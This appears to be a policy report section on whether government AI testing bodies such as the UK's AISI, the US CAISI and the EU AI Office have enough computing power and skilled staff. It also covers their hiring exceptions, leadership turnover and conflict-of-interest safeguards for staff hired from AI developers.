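A law can give a government the right to test a model, but the government still needs computers and skilled staff to do it. The case for close cooperation assumes that the government can't supply these itself. Whether it can supply enough computing power depends on the task. Testing somebody else's model takes very little, while training a frontier model takes an enormous amount. Its ability to hire staff depends more on pay and hiring rules, and Britain has done much better at hiring than the United States.

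### What the testing bodies have

AISI is easily the richest of the three bodies. It received £240 million from the government in 2025, according to Mint, and spends about £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that money is spread over four years, it will raise AISI's annual budget by a little under half.

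The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no supercomputer of its own, but it says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing in two public programmes. One of them, the AI Research Resource, includes Isambard-AI, which opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. Isambard-AI cost about £225 million and contains 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Other researchers use it too, so AISI's priority matters when the machine is busy.

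The government is still adding to this. DSIT (2026) told Parliament in a memorandum that its digital economy unit's capital budget would rise by £150.3 million for 2026–27. Most of the increase will go on expanding the AI Research Resource and on a "Sovereign AI" programme, which also buys shares in start-ups.

CAISI's total budget is about $10 million a year. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips in the cloud, which is sensible for a small body that needs a lot of computing power for only a few weeks. The US government owns some of the world's largest supercomputers, but they belong mainly to the Department of Energy, and CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce.

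The EU AI Office is in a similar position. The EU helped pay for JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 GH200 chips, but it is shared by scientists and companies across Europe, so the AI Office would have to ask for time on it.

### Running a model and changing it

When AISI tests a closed model, the developer's computers usually do most of the computation. AISI needs machines for its simulated networks and some way to pay for the tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt at the Zero Energy network cost $168, so CAISI's annual budget would cover nearly 60,000 attempts. That would leave nothing for the main expense, which is the people who build such networks and read what the models did.

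An open-weight model is different because the tester has to provide the chips. The model's weights have to fit in the chips' memory, together with some working space for the text it is processing. The number of chips is roughly

chips = parameters × bytes per parameter × 1.3 ÷ memory per chip,

where the 1.3 allows 30% for working space. A parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights. Each chip in Isambard-AI has 96 gigabytes of fast memory.

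A model with one trillion parameters, about the size of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (released in 2025), takes up 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter uses one byte. The weights alone would need 11 of Isambard-AI's chips, and working space brings this to 14. Isambard-AI groups its chips in fours, so a tester would use 16. Storing each parameter more precisely, in two bytes, would raise the number to 28.

Either way, AISI would need at most about half a percent of Isambard-AI. A body without a supercomputer could afford to rent chips instead. Rented chips often have slightly less memory and come in groups of eight, so the one-byte version might need 24. At $3 per chip per hour, two weeks would cost about $24,000.

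Changing the model takes more. Someone who retrains every parameter has to store several extra numbers for each one, typically 16 bytes in all, or 16,000 gigabytes for this model. That takes at least 167 chips, and 256 would leave reasonable room. The calculation itself is quick, however. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, and Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters on any one token. A billion tokens of further training would therefore take

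6 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations.

This would take about an hour on 256 chips running at a fifth of their top speed. Other methods need little more memory than running the model does, because they train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged.

AISI can also train small models from scratch, which helps it study how training data affects behaviour. About 500 of Isambard-AI's chips, running at 40% of their top speed, could train a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in a month. In 2025 AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI trained models of nearly that size on much less text, to test whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data made them safer.

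The British government has enough computing power for all these purposes. The US government mostly does too, although CAISI's budget makes every large experiment a difficult choice.

### Training a frontier model

Training a frontier model would take far more than this. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at around 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A GH200 chip can do at most about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision normally used for training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40% of the maximum is a decent result for a large run. If nobody else used Isambard-AI and nothing ever broke, it would need

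5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (5,448 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁸ seconds,

which is a little over seven years.

Changing the assumptions changes the answer, but not enough to make the idea workable. If all the calculations used lower precision, which roughly doubles the speed, the run would still take nearly four years. At Isambard-AI's advertised speed of 21 exaflops, or 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, it would take about nine months, but that speed assumes that the chips use very low precision, take a shortcut that skips half the calculations, and are never idle.

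| Use | Chips | Share of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a closed model | Almost none, since the developer runs it | Close to 0% |
| Running a one-trillion-parameter open-weight model | 16 to 28 | 0.3–0.5% |
| Retraining all of that model's parameters | About 256 | 5% |
| Training a frontier model of 2025 in three months | About 160,000 | 3,000% |

To finish in three months, Britain would need about thirty Isambards. At the original's price, they would cost £6.7 billion, almost half of the £14.1 billion that DSIT may spend on all research and development in 2026–27. Newer chips would lower the cost, but developers also use a lot of computing power on experiments before the final run, which would raise it.

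A richer or more determined government could train a model like those of 2025. JUPITER could finish the training run in about 20 months. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle for a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which could finish in about two months. The United States could therefore train such a model, but it would have to take the machine away from other scientists.

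By then, however, developers would be using far more computing power. The British government plans to expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030, which would cut the seven-year run to four or five months. But the computing power used to train the largest models has been growing about four- or fivefold a year. If that continues for just two years, the total increase will be about as large as the planned British expansion.

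### What owning computers can't do

Owning computers gives a government more freedom with models it already has. Its testers can retrain the models, look inside them and run thousands of attempts without anyone else watching. This allows work like AISI's comparison of open and closed models on cyber tasks.

Having its own compute doesn't give a government access to a closed model. If Anthropic refused to share its next model, no amount of compute would let the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test it. But if a law required Anthropic to hand over the weights, AISI could almost certainly run the model. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but even one with five trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would need only about 140 chips.

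If a developer supplied the weights, testers could also keep their questions private by using public computers, but these would need much better security than an ordinary university computer.

Even well-funded public bodies may continue to rely on developers for models. In October 2026 the British government announced a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for their models to support the work, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Google DeepMind will also contribute expertise. The credits probably cost the companies much less than £200 million to provide, but if the companies withdrew their support, the lab would have to find a lot of money or do without the best models.

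### British computers under foreign control

In July 2026, researchers told MPs that Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). By these figures, Britain controls about one-fortieth of the AI computing capacity on its soil.

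The reason is that foreign cloud companies run most of it through a control plane, the software that controls who can log in and which programs run on which machines. If a company in Seattle, or the American government, decided to lock British users out, the servers would still be in Britain but nobody there could use them. Amro Awad, one of the Oxford researchers, warned that they "could become unusable".

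This affects AISI less than most of the British government. Isambard-AI belongs to a British university, which presumably puts it within the 0.1%. It still relies on Nvidia for its chips and much of its software, so an American export ban could make it hard to repair or replace. But that damage would build over several years, while a cloud company could end access in an afternoon. The warning is a good reason to keep AISI's most important work on machines like Isambard-AI, even when rented chips are cheaper.

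The Oxford researchers also want Britain to join Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and others in building advanced AI through a consortium, much as European countries built Airbus together. They don't think any middle power is likely to reach the frontier alone, and the training figures support that view.

Such a consortium would give its members a frontier model that no foreign company could take away. Its engineers would also learn how these models go wrong during training, which government testers now learn mostly from developers. But this work wouldn't show AISI what Claude or GPT-6 could do. The consortium would become a developer, so somebody independent would have to test its models.

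### Pay and numbers

Governments can rent chips by the hour, but staff are harder to get. The large developers each employ thousands of people. AISI had more than 100 technical staff by March 2026, according to its parent department's annual report (DSIT 2026). The EU AI Office had about 40 people working on AI safety shortly before its powers took effect. CAISI must have far fewer than AISI, because at $200,000 per person a year, its whole budget would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computers.

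AISI's job adverts in 2025 offered technical staff roughly £65,000 to £145,000. More than half of the top figure was a special allowance for technical talent, added to ordinary civil service pay. In the United States, the main federal pay scale stops just below $200,000. In 2025, American developers often advertised research jobs with salaries over $300,000, plus shares that can be worth more than the salary.

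The pay gap is much larger for a few researchers. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, more than AISI spends in a year. Altman had an interest in making a rival look desperate, but no government could compete for researchers who get offers anything like that.

AISI could afford to pay its technical staff more. If it had 100 of them and paid each £145,000, their salaries would total £14.5 million, or 22% of its annual budget. Paying each of them £300,000 would take 45%, a large share, and would cause trouble in a civil service where very few people earn that much. The rules on public pay are at least as much of an obstacle as the amount of money.

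AISI has hired well anyway. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical people into government on lower salaries than companies pay. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Adam Beaumont, then AISI's director, said these people had "answered the call" (Beaumont, 2025). Many researchers care more about the work than the money, and most British academics would earn more at AISI.

Access to models probably helps with recruitment too. An expert who wants to study the newest models before release without working for a company has few other places to go. If developers stopped giving AISI early access, it might lose some of its staff as well as the ability to test models before release. Computing power and interesting open-weight models would keep some of those people, but probably not all.

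### How AISI got round the hiring rules

The British civil service must normally hire through fair and open competition, which can take months. AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, that the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the arrangement the two organisations worked out.

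The law lets the Commission make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. In *Civil Servants*, the minister Gould (2025) told Parliament that specialists can then join for up to two years without a competition to meet an urgent need. AISI argued that it had to start quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. DSIT had already said something similar in its 2024 *Response* to a request for information about its appointments.

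Ordinarily, the Commission would have to approve each senior exception separately. It gave AISI "class approvals" instead:

1. The Commission agreed in advance what kinds of job AISI could fill this way and how it had to assess candidates.
2. AISI put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews.
3. It hired those it wanted without asking the Commission about each one.
4. It reported the appointments, and the Commission checked that it had kept to the conditions.

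The Commission started with a few appointments and allowed more as it came to trust AISI's reports. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people who joined AISI at these levels through such exceptions between April and October 2025. They include the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer and several software engineers. Pay Band 2 is normally director level in the civil service, so AISI was giving some engineers a director's pay or rank.

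All 15 appointments were temporary, and none was a secondment. This matters for independence because AISI's temporary staff, unlike people on secondment, have left their previous employers. But each approval was for only 24 months. The head of testing's approval began in April 2025, so AISI will need to find a replacement, hold a competition or get another approval by the spring of 2027.

Short appointments suit a field that changes quickly, but people leave just as they have become good at the job. They also have to think about their next employer sooner, and for many the most likely one is a developer.

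The leadership has changed even faster. Beaumont had been director for only a few months in December 2025, and Henry de Zoete held the job by the following September. CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the second, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The Associated Press has mentioned other departures from CAISI.

Ministers can disrupt a testing body without meaning to. The British government set up a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade in the summer of 2026. According to Computer Weekly, Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, told the Lords that the change would take 12 months, as long as three generations of frontier models. He wanted assurance that AISI could keep up its momentum in the meantime.

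DSIT's risk register also covers skills in general. During 2025–26 DSIT raised the likelihood that it would fail to build enough of them from "possible" to "likely", though it expected the effect to be smaller than before.

### Skills that only developers have

AISI argued to the Civil Service Commission that the rest of government lacked certain skills. People outside AI companies may still have those skills, since most of what a testing body does resembles work they do.

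| Skill | Where a government can hire it | What only a developer's staff would know |
|---|---|---|
| Designing tests of AI models | Universities and non-profits such as METR | How the model did in the company's own tests |
| Attacking computer networks | Intelligence agencies and security firms | How the company protects itself |
| Judging biological and chemical risks | Universities and defence laboratories | What dangerous material the model learned from |
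| Experiments on people | Psychology departments | How customers behave in private |
| Studying a model's insides | Universities, using open-weight models | Whether the methods work on the newest closed model |
| Training a model at the largest scale | Hardly anywhere outside the developers | Almost all of it |

AISI's research directors come from both academia and industry. Chris Summerfield runs a laboratory at the University of Oxford that studies how people process information, and Pawan Mudigonda came from Google DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaEvolve, a system that uses AI to improve computer programs.

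The skills in the table's last row matter more than they might seem to. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows which results look suspicious and which questions a company would rather not answer. A tester without that background may accept an explanation that a former developer would reject. This is a strong reason for governments to hire at least some staff from developers.

Former employees' knowledge goes out of date, though. At Lord Tarassenko's rate of three generations a year, someone who left a developer two years ago has missed six. Supporters of close cooperation can fairly say that a testing body needs a steady supply of new information, which a few former employees can't provide. The alternative is to keep hiring people who have recently left developers, which AISI's two-year appointments make easier.

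Hiring from non-profits avoids only some of the conflict of interest. The field is small, and many people at non-profits used to work for developers. METR's founder, for example, came from OpenAI. Non-profits also need access to developers' models, so their staff may have learned to be tactful with those companies.

### Collin Burns

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost the top job at CAISI within days of getting it. His case shows that a government can quickly lose someone it hires from developers during a political dispute.

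The accounts disagree about how it happened. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick that Burns had been ousted four days into the job, and that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked there. But *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that he was still going through the joining process when the Commerce Department picked Fall instead. A Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

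Khanna is a Democrat with a reason to criticise the administration, and Mitchell relied on unnamed sources as well as the department's statement. But all the accounts agree that the government chose Burns and then quickly changed its mind, and most connect this with Anthropic.

Burns had a real conflict of interest. In April CAISI had testing agreements with only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he had worked for both. If he had stayed out of every decision about his former employers, he would have had no part in testing under CAISI's agreements until it reached three new ones in May.

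But that doesn't seem to be what worried the White House. None of these accounts mentions an objection to his time at OpenAI. Anthropic was the company that had refused the Pentagon's demands, and officials may have feared that Burns would side with it in that dispute. If so, the problem was political, and giving up his Anthropic shares could not have solved it.

His successor, Fall, had no such ties, so his appointment avoided the appearance of a conflict of interest. Fall had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. But he left after three months, so choosing an outsider didn't make CAISI any more stable.

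The next expert who considers such a job will have noticed how much Burns gave up for a post he held only briefly. A government that wants independent expertise has to persuade candidates that this won't happen to them, and a higher salary would only partly help.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest over shares is to sell them. American law makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in decisions that affect their own financial interests, so a CAISI director with Anthropic shares would have to sell them or stay out of anything that could affect the company. Officials who sell for this reason can often put off paying tax on the profit. That helps people whose shares have risen a lot in value, but not those who give up shares they haven't yet earned.

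Divestment deals only with money. Someone who sells every share may still have close friends at the company, or hope to go back. Governments therefore also use recusal, which keeps officials away from matters involving a former employer. American ethics rules generally require this for a year after an official joins the government.

A large institute can fairly easily recuse staff from testing their former employers' models. Suppose ten people at AISI can lead a biology test, of whom four came from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. AISI would still have six people to test OpenAI's models and seven to test Anthropic's. If CAISI had only two such people and both came from OpenAI, it would have to choose between a conflict of interest and not testing OpenAI's models. A bigger staff therefore helps an institute stay independent as well as do more work.

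Recusal also wastes some of the knowledge that made the person worth hiring. A former Anthropic engineer knows most about Anthropic's models, and much of that knowledge is out of date after a year away from them. A reasonable compromise would be to let the engineer explain how Anthropic trains and tests its models, but have somebody else choose the tests and write the report.

Rules about jobs after government are just as important, because a tester who hopes to work at Google DeepMind may judge it leniently. In Britain, senior officials need permission for outside jobs they take within two years of leaving, and the government can attach conditions or ask them to wait. In the United States, senior officials generally can't lobby their old agency for at least a year, although they can often work for a company the agency deals with.

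A waiting period before joining a developer can be very expensive for a researcher who leaves government. Suppose she could earn £350,000 a year at a developer but works at AISI for two years on £145,000, giving up £410,000. If she then has to wait a year before joining a developer, and spends it at a university on £80,000, she loses another £270,000. The waiting period increases her loss by two-thirds, and a researcher with a mortgage might reasonably decide not to apply to AISI.

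The government could pay staff who leave for AI developers to wait before starting their new jobs. Six months at AISI's top salary would cost £72,500 per person, or £1.45 million a year if 20 people left annually, which is about 2% of AISI's budget. The delay would weaken the link between a favourable report and a quick job offer. By the time the researchers started work, some of what they knew about rival companies' unreleased models would also have become public.
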